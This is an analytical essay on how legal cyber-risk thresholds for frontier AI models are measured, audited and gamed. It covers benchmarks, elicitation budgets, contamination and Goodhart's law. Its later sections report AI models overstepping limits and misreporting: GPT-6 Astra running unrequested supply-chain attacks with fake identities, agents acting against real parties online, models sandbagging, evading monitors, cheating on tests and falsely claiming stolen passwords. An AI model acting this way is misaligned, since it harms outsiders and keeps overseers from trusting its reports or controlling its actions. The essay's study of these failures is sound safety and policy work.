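Desai (2026) discusses who audits the AI auditors in *Schellman CEO* and sees a "giant loophole" in the accord. Her firm sells AI assurance, so it has a stake in the answer. California tries to answer the question with its two laws.

| Instrument | Does a developer have to submit to it? | Ability, or the developer's own policy? | Right to rerun tests on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
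| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Policy, along with the act's other duties | Not stated |
| California SB 813 | No | Potentially ability | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| California AB 1405 | No; it binds the auditors | Policy and controls required by state law | None |
| White House accord | No; voluntary | Whether the company's controls work | Not stated |

Auditing compliance is still worthwhile, because an Illinois auditor could investigate a dispute like the one over OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. But the auditor would be of little use against a developer that followed its own procedure perfectly while setting its threshold too high or using too small a budget. To catch these problems, the law would have to include the five requirements or oblige each developer to put them in its framework.

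### A common floor for cyber thresholds

Developers' results need to be comparable because safeguards are expensive. If one company can release a model under a loose threshold while claiming to be as careful as its rivals, the rivals face pressure to loosen theirs. Anterola and colleagues, who include researchers at Brown University and the AI safety centre CeSIA, propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it to relieve that pressure. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

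They first compare the cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's only threshold describe roughly the same harm, so a common threshold looks feasible at that level. OpenAI's Critical threshold has no counterpart at the other two companies. The comparison treats Anthropic as having no cyber threshold because it dropped the category from its scaling policy in February 2026. This is too strong, since Anthropic's separate compliance framework contains cyber tiers.

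Even the two similar thresholds can give different verdicts on one model, because OpenAI's depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much harm to expect. Anterola and colleagues translate between them with a standard formula, which they apply to each type of attack and then add up:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

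In a hypothetical case, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year to divert company payrolls. If 2% succeed and each success costs $50,000, the annual loss is $10 million. With a model's help they make 15,000 attempts and 3% succeed, so the loss rises to $22.5 million and the model accounts for $12.5 million of it. If the developer sells only to vetted customers and this cuts harmful use to a tenth, the model accounts for $1.25 million. Two models with the same score can therefore pose very different dangers, depending on who can use them.

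By one calculation, a model like Mythos Preview, open to the public through an online interface, would cause about $68 billion of extra harm a year. Safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the harm below $1 billion.

These figures are very rough. They are based on an estimate of global cybercrime losses of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and the effects of AI and of restricted access are the researchers' own assumptions. About 73% of the extra harm comes from phishing and other commonplace attacks. The figures don't account for defenders using AI too. The $1 billion here is an annual total, whereas California's law counts damage from a single incident.

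The proposal sensibly doesn't tie the trigger to the dollar figures. Its floor has several levels, and a model reaches the lowest if it completes The Last Ones at a rate distinguishable from zero. Every tester would allow 100 million tokens per attempt, use the same agent software and register the number of attempts beforehand. Higher levels cover finding real flaws and breaking into hardened targets, both without human help.

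They prefer "more than zero" to a figure such as 5%, which someone would have to defend. No model released before 2026 had completed the range, so the first completions were also a real change.

The lowest rung has a statistical problem. It applies when the lower end of an exact confidence interval (the Clopper–Pearson interval) is above zero, a condition meant to stop a single lucky run from deciding the matter. But one success is always enough to meet it. One takeover in 10 attempts, for example, gives a lower end of 0.25%. A model whose true success rate is 5% has a 40% chance of at least one takeover in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. If each developer registers its own number of attempts, a cautious company that runs many will be caught more often than a careless one that runs few. The floor needs to set the same number for every developer.

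Two models from April 2026 illustrate what a common floor would change. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both completed the range at least once. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, but Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold. The proposed floor would have required stronger safeguards from both companies.

Results are hard to audit and compare partly because companies often rely on private tests. The Last Ones still lacks independent replication, which is one of the researchers' own criteria for choosing a test. To judge a claim that restricted access makes a model safe, an auditor would need data on how often false identities pass customer checks, users evade monitoring and thieves take over approved accounts. Much of this data may not be public.

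The largest obstacle is legal. Anterola and colleagues say their floor can be partly verified now but not enforced, because no body can compel the necessary audits and punish a company that misses a shared minimum. They see the EU Code, or a successor to California's law, as the most likely route to enforcement.

### The same score from different budgets

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each report that their model completes an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. Alder allowed 10 million tokens per attempt and Birch allowed 100 million. Anterola and colleagues cite tests on this range in which increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. With Birch's budget, Alder's model might therefore complete between 16 and about 25 steps. If the legal threshold is 20 steps at 100 million tokens, Birch's model is below it, but Alder's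 result doesn't establish whether its model is too.

The companies could narrow the gap by also publishing their scores at half the budget. Say Alder's model averages 13.2 steps at 5 million tokens, and Birch's averages 15.7 at 50 million. Dividing each model's gain from the doubled budget by log₁₀ 2, as McFadyen and colleagues do, shows that Alder's model gains about 9 steps per tenfold increase in tokens and Birch's gains about 1. At that rate, Alder's model would reach about 25 steps at 100 million tokens. This is good reason to suspect that it belongs above the line, but only a run at 100 million would settle it.

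CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, has a similar problem. The best model in the one public study that Anterola and colleagues cite solved about 20%. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5, but on a subset of the tasks and with its own internal software. GPT-5.5 is surely better than the models in the earlier study, but the two scores don't show how much better. Anterola and colleagues left OpenAI's version out of their comparison because nobody independent had checked it and no other models had comparable scores.

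### When the test itself is wrong

An auditor can confirm every detail of a score and still miss a fault in the test. Developers long competed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the repair. In February 2026, The Decoder reported, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

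The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked problems that models tended to fail. The 82 known cases make up 16% of the 500, so if those tests always rejected correct work, a perfect programmer would score no more than about 84%. Auditing failures can reveal tests that are too strict, but not those that are too lenient. For a hazard definition, someone also has to examine the passes, because a model may have used a shortcut that wouldn't exist on a real target.

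Suppose a law relied on a cyber test with similar faults, and imposed duties on the developer of any model that solved at least 350 of its 500 tasks. A developer releases a model without safeguards after it solved 356, and the regulator alleges a breach. The developer could argue that 82 of the tasks are broken. Tests that reject correct solutions lower the score, so the model is probably more capable than its score suggests, but a judge might still lose confidence in the test as a whole.

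The developer would do better to argue that the model had seen ten of its solved tasks in training. Without them it solved 346, which is below the threshold. The regulator could reply that the model might have solved some of the ten anyway, but would have to show this with new tasks.

The regulator would have the opposite difficulty with a model that solved 320 tasks, none of them among the 82 broken ones. It could exclude the broken tasks and point out that the model solved 320 of the remaining 418, or 77%, which is above the intended threshold of 70%. The developer would answer that it had relied on the published test, under which its model was exempt. This argument about fair notice is strong for the model already released, but not for the next one.

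To prepare for these disputes, the law could treat a breach as proved only if the model stays above the threshold when the regulator counts every credibly disputed task as a failure. Corrections that raise a score could apply only to later releases. The law should also fund audits of the test by somebody other than the developers, because they have a stake in the results. OpenAI may well have been right about SWE-bench Verified, for example, but its own models had competed on it.

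### Whether a common test makes everyone blind together

A fault in a shared test affects every developer that uses it. If the test does not measure persuasion, five companies can all pass it and release models that are good at persuading employees to reveal their passwords. If they had used five different tests, the argument goes, at least one might have detected the danger. A legal minimum could also lead companies to cut the other tests they now run, even if the law allows them to continue.

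But separate tests give less protection than this suggests, because each developer normally tests only its own model. Suppose all five models are dangerous and each test has a 20% chance of missing the danger. One common test has a 20% chance of missing all five models, and otherwise misses none. Five independent tests have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of missing at least one. Both approaches miss one model on average. The common test is worse if the main fear is that every developer fails at once, but better if a single dangerous model is enough to cause a disaster.

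In practice the five private tests wouldn't be independent either. Their designers all find the same skills easy to score, so the tests are likely to leave out the same things, and outsiders can't press for better tests because they can't see what is missing. By contrast, AISI published the fact that The Last Ones has no human defenders, so critics can press for a better range.

Different tests help most when several are applied to the same model. A regulator could keep the common test as a minimum and have an independent laboratory run all five companies' private tests on each company's model, without showing the tasks to competitors. If the tests missed dangers independently of one another, the chance that all five missed a given danger would fall to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The true figure would be higher because the tests share some gaps, but the laboratory would at least find out where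 they disagree.

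## Finding out how much risk the tests miss

A test can have a clear pass mark, full transcripts and the same settings for every developer, and still be inaccurate on the day a regulator adopts it. Critics of measurable definitions say that most of these errors understate how dangerous models are. Checking this requires finding out whether a score reflects everything the model can do, and how much damage attackers would cause if they used the model.

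### From a score to real damage

Lukošiūtė and Swanda object that a score is only part of a risk assessment. They are mainly concerned with damage, and they judge severity by asking which attackers would want the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it lets people attack who couldn't before.

The formula for expected harm that Anterola and colleagues use includes how often attackers try, the chance that an attack succeeds, and how much damage it does. A test estimates only the chance of success. Suppose model A succeeds in 80% of attacks but costs so much to run that criminals use it only 100 times a year. Model B succeeds in 40%, but it is cheap and criminals use it 10,000 times a year. If each success costs the victim $50,000, A causes $4 million of damage a year and B causes $200 million. If duties applied only to models that succeed in at least 50% of attacks,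 they would cover A but not B.

Tests can also overstate risk if attackers ignore a tool that scores well. Researchers had shown that language models could write effective phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. The technology was cheap and easy to use, and its fluent writing might get past spam filters. Yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw them rise gradually until March 2023 and then drop suddenly. It attributed the drop to the closure of a service that offered free web addresses.

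Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably never the hard part. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails unconvincing on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how convincingly a model writes emails measures something many scammers don't want. The two researchers accept that criminals may simply have been slow to adopt the tools.

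Their case study concerns a modest kind of misuse, in which an attacker asks a chatbot for help with small technical steps. They wrote 100 requests that sounded like ordinary system administration, such as how to search a Linux computer's process files for the keys that programs use to log in to other services. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90–99% of these requests and answered 33–55% correctly. The same models complied with only 8–34% of a public set of more openly malicious requests.

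Despite those figures, Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be only moderate. The chatbots helped people who already had some technical knowledge work and learn faster, but they did not make attacks dramatically cheaper, let attackers reach far more victims, or enable a novice to carry out a whole attack.

The case study supports the claim that a capability score is not an estimate of risk. It doesn't show that scores understate risk, because here the score suggested more danger than the researchers thought there was. It is also only limited evidence that scores overstate risk, because the "moderate" rating was the researchers' own judgment rather than a finding from attack data, and none of the 100 requests was about getting into a network or moving between the machines inside it. The researchers added that their conclusion might change if a much more accurate model without safety training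 became free to download.

### Skills missing from the tests

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to find out which skills the usual tests neglect. They used more than 12,000 observed attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to pick out seven common types of attack. They then looked for the steps that require the most time and expertise from attackers, and chose 50 unpublished challenges to test those steps.

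The company's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges. Its success rate was 40% on challenges about staying hidden and 6.25% on those about exploiting software flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that existing tests gave too little attention to evading detection and keeping a foothold in a network. A definition based only on exploiting flaws would have missed what this model did best. The researchers suspect that it did better at hiding partly because those challenges required fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands.

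More recent results point in the opposite direction. When Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on single tasks, the model averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws but only 52% on evasion. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 85% and 51%. Gemini was tested on a different set of challenges, so its 40% is not comparable with Astra's 52%. But a regulator who looked only at Astra's exploit score would overestimate how well it could hide.

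The way a definition combines test scores therefore determines whether a missing skill makes the definition too lenient. If duties apply when a model passes any one of several tests, leaving out a test can only exempt more models. If duties depend on an average score, leaving out a skill at which models are weak raises the average, so the definition can cover models that a complete set of tests would have exempted. Critics who say that omissions always understate danger are assuming that passing any one test is enough to trigger the duties.

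Even a broad set of tests can miss attacks that work by deceiving people. Phishing is one of DeepMind's seven types of attack, but none of the three kinds of challenge that Rodriguez and colleagues describe involves persuading anyone. These tests would protect the invented water company, whose engineer gave away a password over the telephone, no better than the ten puzzles would.

### Ability that testers fail to bring out

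A tester with a small budget can underestimate a skill even when the test covers it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could add to a model's skill with very little money and no outside help. The study used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a fairly small model that anyone can download, and capture-the-flag challenges from a competition for high school students.

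With its basic software, the model averaged 58% on 36 test challenges. The researchers then tried five ways of improving it:

- They let it attempt each challenge again, up to ten times.
- They let it take more steps within each attempt.
- After a failure, they had the model revise the instructions for its next attempt.
- They trained it further on 33 of its own successful attempts at other challenges.
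- They had it redesign the order in which it planned, used its tools and checked its work.

With eight hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, the best result was a relative gain of more than 40%, from a baseline score of 58% to at least 81%. The computing time cost less than $36. Having the model revise its own instructions worked best. If a law had set the threshold at 70%, the model would have been exempt when the developer tested it, but well above the threshold after an attacker had spent eight hours on it.

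Part of this gain comes from the scoring. The baseline is the success rate on a single attempt, but the improved score counts a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. A tester who already allows ten attempts will have found some of the ability that a single attempt misses. The improvement was largest where an attacker can start again after a failure, for example when taking apart a program on their own computer. A login page that locks the account after a few wrong guesses prevents such retries.

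The study used one small model and fairly easy puzzles, so a drafter could not use its 40% figure to correct a modern model's score on a cyber range. Wei and colleagues also make a more widely useful recommendation, that testers should keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and should show that it has stopped.

Government testers accept that their own results have the same weakness. According to Engadget, AISI said its tests on the hardened range Zero Energy showed only the minimum that the Astra models could do. The models had behaved in ways AISI hadn't seen before, so it believed they could probably do more than it reported.

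A model might also underperform on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. OpenAI's framework suggests either finding a way around it or assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model could have scored. The upper limit makes sense for safety but is hard to use in law, because a developer could fairly object to duties based on a score its model never achieved.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

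A test of ability measures what a model does when a tester gives it a goal, not what it does without being told to. In September 2026, AISI published tests of how often OpenAI's models attacked software outside the scope of their assignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Such an attack hides malicious code in software that other people will later install.

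Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes the steps Astra took in a supply chain attack. Astra found third-party software, wrote malicious code for it and invented several identities. It used these identities to submit harmless contributions and post comments supporting its own work, until a reviewer approved the malicious code. It often asked for permission before attacking, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as a yes.

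AISI's percentages would fit 14 of 48 runs for Astra and 3 of 48 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those were the counts, the 95% intervals would be about 18–43% and 2–17%, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference. But the 29.2% doesn't estimate how often Astra would attack strangers in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that block such activity and had given the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, which gave it a reason to try something else. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, complete attacks still happened, but only occasionally. Astra may also have noticed that the environment was a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

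An earlier incident makes it harder to dismiss the finding as a product of the simulation. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, or about 8%, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to the AISI statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what else they could or couldn't use it for.

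Two models that each take over a simulated network in 40% of attempts would get the same classification under a definition based only on ability, even if one regularly attacks outsiders and the other never does. The EU Code allows developers to include a model's tendencies in their tiers, but they must still define the tiers by what the model can do.

The omission probably mattered little for Astra. OpenAI had already designated the model Critical because of its abilities, and says its safeguards at that level must address the model's own unauthorised actions as well as malicious users. The omission is more serious for a model just below the ability threshold that has a strong tendency to exceed its instructions, because it may get neither kind of safeguard.

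It would be hard to close the gap with a pass mark for tendencies. OpenAI's own tests found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but AISI found that Astra completed unrequested attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both results could be correct, because a model may stay within limits in one situation and exceed them in another. A ranking that reverses when the test situation changes is a poor basis for deciding which developer must delay a release.

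### Dangers that have no threshold

Some dangers have no threshold at all, because OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet all five of its rules. One rule is that the danger must be measurable, which means that OpenAI can "construct or adopt" tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm."

Five areas were in this position in 2025: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, independent replication, undermining safeguards, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI gave two general reasons, and only one was about measurement. It said some of these abilities needed more research before anyone could measure them rigorously, while others do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks.

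The measurability rule has a sensible purpose. OpenAI wants to use its thresholds to identify when a model has become capable enough to pose a serious risk, so that safeguards are ready in time. If the company tracked a danger it couldn't test for, nobody could say when the duties began. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked categories as areas where the company already has mature evaluations.

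But the rule also means that a lack of good tests can have the same effect as a lack of danger. Suppose two abilities are equally likely to contribute to a disaster, but researchers have spent five years building tests for one and have barely started on the other. Under the rule, only the first gets a threshold, while the other gets a research programme. This streetlight effect can only understate the total danger, because an ability without a threshold doesn't count as a reason for holding back a model.

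OpenAI did attach some consequences to the untracked areas. For example, if testers discover that a model rated High in a tracked category can undermine its safeguards, the model needs safeguards that work despite that ability. A model that was good at evading its developer's controls but below High in every tracked category would not trigger this requirement.

Persuasion is outside the framework. OpenAI didn't give measurability as the reason in its announcement. It deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its tools in political campaigns, and investigations of misuse. Those policies may well be suitable for political propaganda, but they contain no threshold for a model that is unusually good at persuading employees to let an intruder in.

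### What real attacks can settle

A serious attack would be good evidence that a threshold was in the wrong place if investigators knew which model the attackers had used and how its developer had classified it beforehand. The best-known candidate is the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Anthropic said a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude for most of the hands-on work in attempts to break into about 30 organisations, and that a few of the attempts succeeded. Irregular cites the campaign as a sign that AI agents may be moving towards running such operations semi-autonomously, and eventually without people.

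The danger came more from scale than from technical skill. The group relied largely on ordinary hacking tools, but Claude let a few people work on many targets at once. A test of whether a model can complete one very difficult attack provides little information about how many easier ones it can run at the same time.

At the time, however, Anthropic had no numerical cyber threshold, so the model could not have been wrongly placed below one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy described dangerous cyber abilities in words and attached no fixed level of safeguards to them. The safety levels it assigned to its models in 2025 depended mainly on other dangers, such as help with biological and chemical weapons. The campaign is therefore a good argument for having a cyber threshold, but it can't show that a measurable one would have understated the danger. Anthropic also said that Claude sometimes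 claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers couldn't rely on its reports of success.

An AI-assisted attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November 2026 did much more visible damage than the earlier one but is even less useful as evidence about tests. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that on the fifth day millions of benefit claimants still couldn't use many of the department's online services, and that the government had not said who was responsible. Nobody can compare the damage with a test score until somebody identifies the model and what it contributed.

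### When scores overstate the danger

Many cyber tests are easier than the attacks they represent. In Zero Energy, nobody watches for intruders. The network is small and has no real users, no forgotten old equipment, and none of the cloud services that most organisations use to manage logins. The model's only goal was to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password.

Because of the router mistake, the models also began from what AISI called "assumed compromise," though without login details, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A real attacker would first have to reach that position, then avoid or outpace the security team. AISI plans to run the next version from one starting position outside the network and another inside it, which should show how much the models' success depended on starting inside.

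Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against reading this result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones. So the score probably overstates the danger to a bank that has people watching its network all night, but may understate it for a small council with twenty-year-old servers and nobody on duty after five.

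Another reason tests of single tasks can overstate danger is that an attacker has to complete the tasks in sequence. If a model succeeds at each of ten necessary steps 90% of the time and gets only one try at each, it will complete all ten in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰).

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* measures this problem. Irregular turns real incidents into attack trees, which are diagrams of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. It then builds new simulated organisations around these trees. Some contain monitoring tools that respond to the intruder, or simulated employees, some easier to fool than others. The model has to plan, choose between routes and recover from its own mistakes. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how realistic they are.

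The results of Irregular's tests in 2026 show a large gap between single tasks and whole scenarios:

| Average success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks (single tasks) | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws (single tasks) | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion (single tasks) | 51% | 52% |
| Whole scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |

Somebody who had seen only GPT-5.6 Sol's results on network attacks and exploits would have greatly overestimated its chance of completing a whole operation. Irregular argues that task-only tests hide a model's failures to combine its skills and "therefore underestimate operational risk," but hiding failures would make the model look more dangerous than it is. A better argument for Irregular's conclusion is that its scenarios may reveal that a model can deceive employees or guide a beginner through an attack, which single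 tasks don't measure.

This overstatement can disappear quickly as models improve, because task scores can't rise above 100% and the results on whole scenarios catch up. Astra averaged 59%, but it succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios, so the average understates the danger from an attacker who can try repeatedly.

Artificial test conditions don't always exaggerate a model's abilities as much as they seem to, either. Astra found a flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps such code away from the rest of the computer. With the sandbox on, the flaw alone would not have given Astra control of the browser. But in separate tests, OpenAI saw Astra build a complete attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer underneath. Cheating can also inflate scores, and AISI found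 that every model it checked had tried to cheat.

Some abilities look frightening in the laboratory but do little damage outside it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point to research on adversarial examples, small changes to an image that make an AI system misidentify it. The landmark paper, from 2013, has more than 18,000 citations. Yet they found a striking absence of documented cases in which criminals had used mathematically generated examples to cause harm in a working system. People who try to fool such systems tend to use something simpler, such as a mask.

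However, an absence of harm is hard to interpret. Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. And if a developer restricts a model because it scored highly, and the model then causes no damage, the restrictions may be the reason. A regulator who treated the lack of damage as proof that the score was exaggerated might remove the restrictions that kept the model from doing harm.

### The direction and size of the error

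The critics are right that scores are too low when a tester puts less effort into elicitation than an attacker would. They are also right that the definition misses dangers that have no test, at least where any one test is enough to trigger duties. These errors are systematic, because better testing or a wider set of tests would nearly always bring more models under the definition.

The claim fails when critics extend it to real-world damage. Tests can make a model look more dangerous than it is if they use undefended networks, unintentionally help the model or cover only single tasks. A model that scores well may also be of little use to criminals. But a weaker model can do more damage than a stronger one if it is cheap and thousands of people use it.

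The measured errors are large in both directions. Wei and colleagues found more than 20 percentage points of ability that a basic test had missed, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58 points lower on whole scenarios than on exploiting flaws. These figures come from different models and tasks, so subtracting one from the other can't show whether tests overstate danger on balance. Errors about how many attackers will use a model could be larger still, as the example of models A and B shows, and the size of the error from untested dangers is unknown.

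To estimate how often a definition misses dangerous models, a regulator could identify the model used in each serious attack, look up how the developer had classed it before the attack, and count the models that were below the threshold. If 5 of 20 attacks involved such models, the miss rate would be 25%, with a 95% interval of about 11–47%. This estimate would leave out attacks in which nobody discovered that AI was used. It would also count as misses some models that were harmless until an attacker combined them with better tools.

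The regulator can use what is already known about the direction of each error without waiting for 20 disasters. Failing an easy test is better evidence of safety than failing a hard one, so the definition should let developers avoid expensive duties if their model fails on an undefended network despite a large budget and many attempts. It should give much less weight to a failure on a well-defended network. Neither failure is evidence about skills that the network didn't test.

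## Keeping the tests from being gamed or outgrown

A test that is accurate when a regulator adopts it can become misleading later. Once a company's permission to release a model depends on a score, the company has a reason to change the score, and it can sometimes do so without making the model less dangerous. Models also improve, so a test that was hard in August may be fairly easy by November.

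### How a measure fails under pressure

Economists call the first problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In his words, an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, all of which can affect a cyber test.

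In the *regressional* form, selecting by a score also selects for luck, because the score is the true quantity plus noise. Suppose duties apply unless a model is clearly below 50% on a cyber range, which over 100 attempts means 40 successes or fewer. A model whose true success rate is exactly 50% has about a 3% chance of scoring that low. If its developer trains ten nearly identical versions, tests them all and submits the one with the lowest score, the chance rises to about 25%. Every inexact measure has this effect, but the regulator can reduce it by making the developer name the version before testing starts.

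The *extremal* form occurs when scores move outside the range in which testers observed the link between score and danger. A higher puzzle score probably meant a better hacker when models could work for only a short time. Newer models can work for much longer and solve some puzzles by brute force, trying one possibility after another. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that longer working time was driving the rise in ability, and that defenders would catch such attacks "pretty easily". Twenty points gained this way may therefore add little danger to a well-monitored bank.

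In the *causal* form, the regulator's own action breaks the link between scores and danger. A regulator might notice that models trained on published puzzle solutions tend to be good attackers, and order developers to remove the solutions from their training data. Scores would fall, but if the ability to attack comes mainly from general programming skill, the models would be about as dangerous as before and the old pass mark would be too high.

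The *adversarial* form involves somebody whose aims differ from the regulator's. For example, a developer could train its model to fail the ten water-company puzzles while leaving the rest of its abilities unchanged.

Legal duties under a hazard definition give developers a reason to want low scores, unlike the usual examples of Goodhart's law, in which everyone wants a high score. Ordinary training and marketing still push scores up, so an ageing cyber test can overstate or understate the hazard.

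### Four causes of a misleading score

A regulator who suspects that a score is wrong needs to know the cause, because the checks differ.

| Cause | Does the developer intend it? | Usual effect on the score | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate gaming | Yes | Lowers it, to avoid duties | Train the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps |
| Unintended training towards the test | No | Raises it | Use a different test of the same ability |
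| Contamination | Usually not | Raises it | Compare old tasks with new ones of equal difficulty |
| The model recognises the test | Not necessarily | Either | Compare an obvious test with one that looks like ordinary work |

Auditors may not be able to detect deliberate failure by reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes trials in which OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, and Astra could underperform on tests without being caught. These trials aren't evidence that Astra does so unprompted, but a developer with a motive could give the same instruction.

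Unintended training towards a test is harder to see because nobody has done anything wrong. Staff choose training tasks and tools that improve their internal scores, and after a year the model is especially good at that kind of test. A second test can expose this. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did far better than GPT-5 on OpenAI's own capture-the-flag challenges. But the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that in outside testing by Irregular, the new model solved 26 of 41 challenges, while GPT-5 solved 29. The improvement may have been specific to OpenAI's test. However, Irregular lacked time to make full use of a feature that lets the new model work for longer, so its result may be too low.

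OpenAI takes its capture-the-flag challenges from public sources, so contamination is a constant risk. Models can also find answers during a test if they have internet access. OpenAI switched off web browsing in one of its biology tests for this reason (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026).

To measure contamination, a tester needs fresh tasks and a way to show that they are no harder than the old ones. Suppose a new model solves 80% of the old tasks and 60% of the fresh ones, while an earlier model, whose training ended before anyone published the old tasks, solves 40% of each set. The two sets are then about equally hard, and contamination probably explains most of the new model's 20-point gap.

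OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how people will grade, reward or monitor it. If the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result, OpenAI calls it oversight gaming. OpenAI can measure only the metagaming that a model writes down, and it found Astra better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes. The absence of written metagaming is therefore weaker evidence that Astra isn't metagaming than it would be for its predecessor. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident were mainly motivated by learning how their evaluation was scored.

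### How quickly models outgrow a test

GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). GPT-5-Codex, released between the two, scored 50%, according to *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a commentary on the November release.

The newer model's 76% is a pass@12 score, not the share of its attempts that succeed. OpenAI runs each challenge 16 times, and pass@12 counts a challenge as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in only 10% of its attempts at a challenge has about a 72% chance of solving it by this measure (1 − 0.9¹²). A moderate improvement in the success rate per attempt can therefore produce a very large rise in the score.

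OpenAI attributes much of the rise to compaction, a technique that lets a model keep working after it has filled its working memory. In the November tests, the model could fill that memory up to ten times. It also passed four simulated network attacks that GPT-5 had failed. OpenAI's safety advisers nonetheless concluded that it hadn't reached High, and recommended making the tests harder.

OpenAI considered excellent results on its three cyber tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* argues instead that a company should treat a model that excels at every test as High, or give it a harder test. OpenAI came close to that position in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to pass the thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI treated the model as High because the company could no longer rule out that level of ability.

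By then some of the tests could barely distinguish one model from the next. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench, a set of attacks on flawed web applications that OpenAI uses to measure consistency, it scored 90% against the older model's 87%. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent to be High. If each of the 34 challenges had three runs, the gap is about 3 successes in 102, which could easily be chance. OpenAI also looked at simulated networks and other evidence, so that gap may not have decided the classification, but under a law that relied on CVE-Bench alone, any distinction between the two models would have depended largely on it.

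### What a saturated test can still show

A test is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. If the legal pass mark is 50%, a model that solves 98 of 100 tasks is clearly above it, provided the successes are genuine, and progress by other models doesn't change that.

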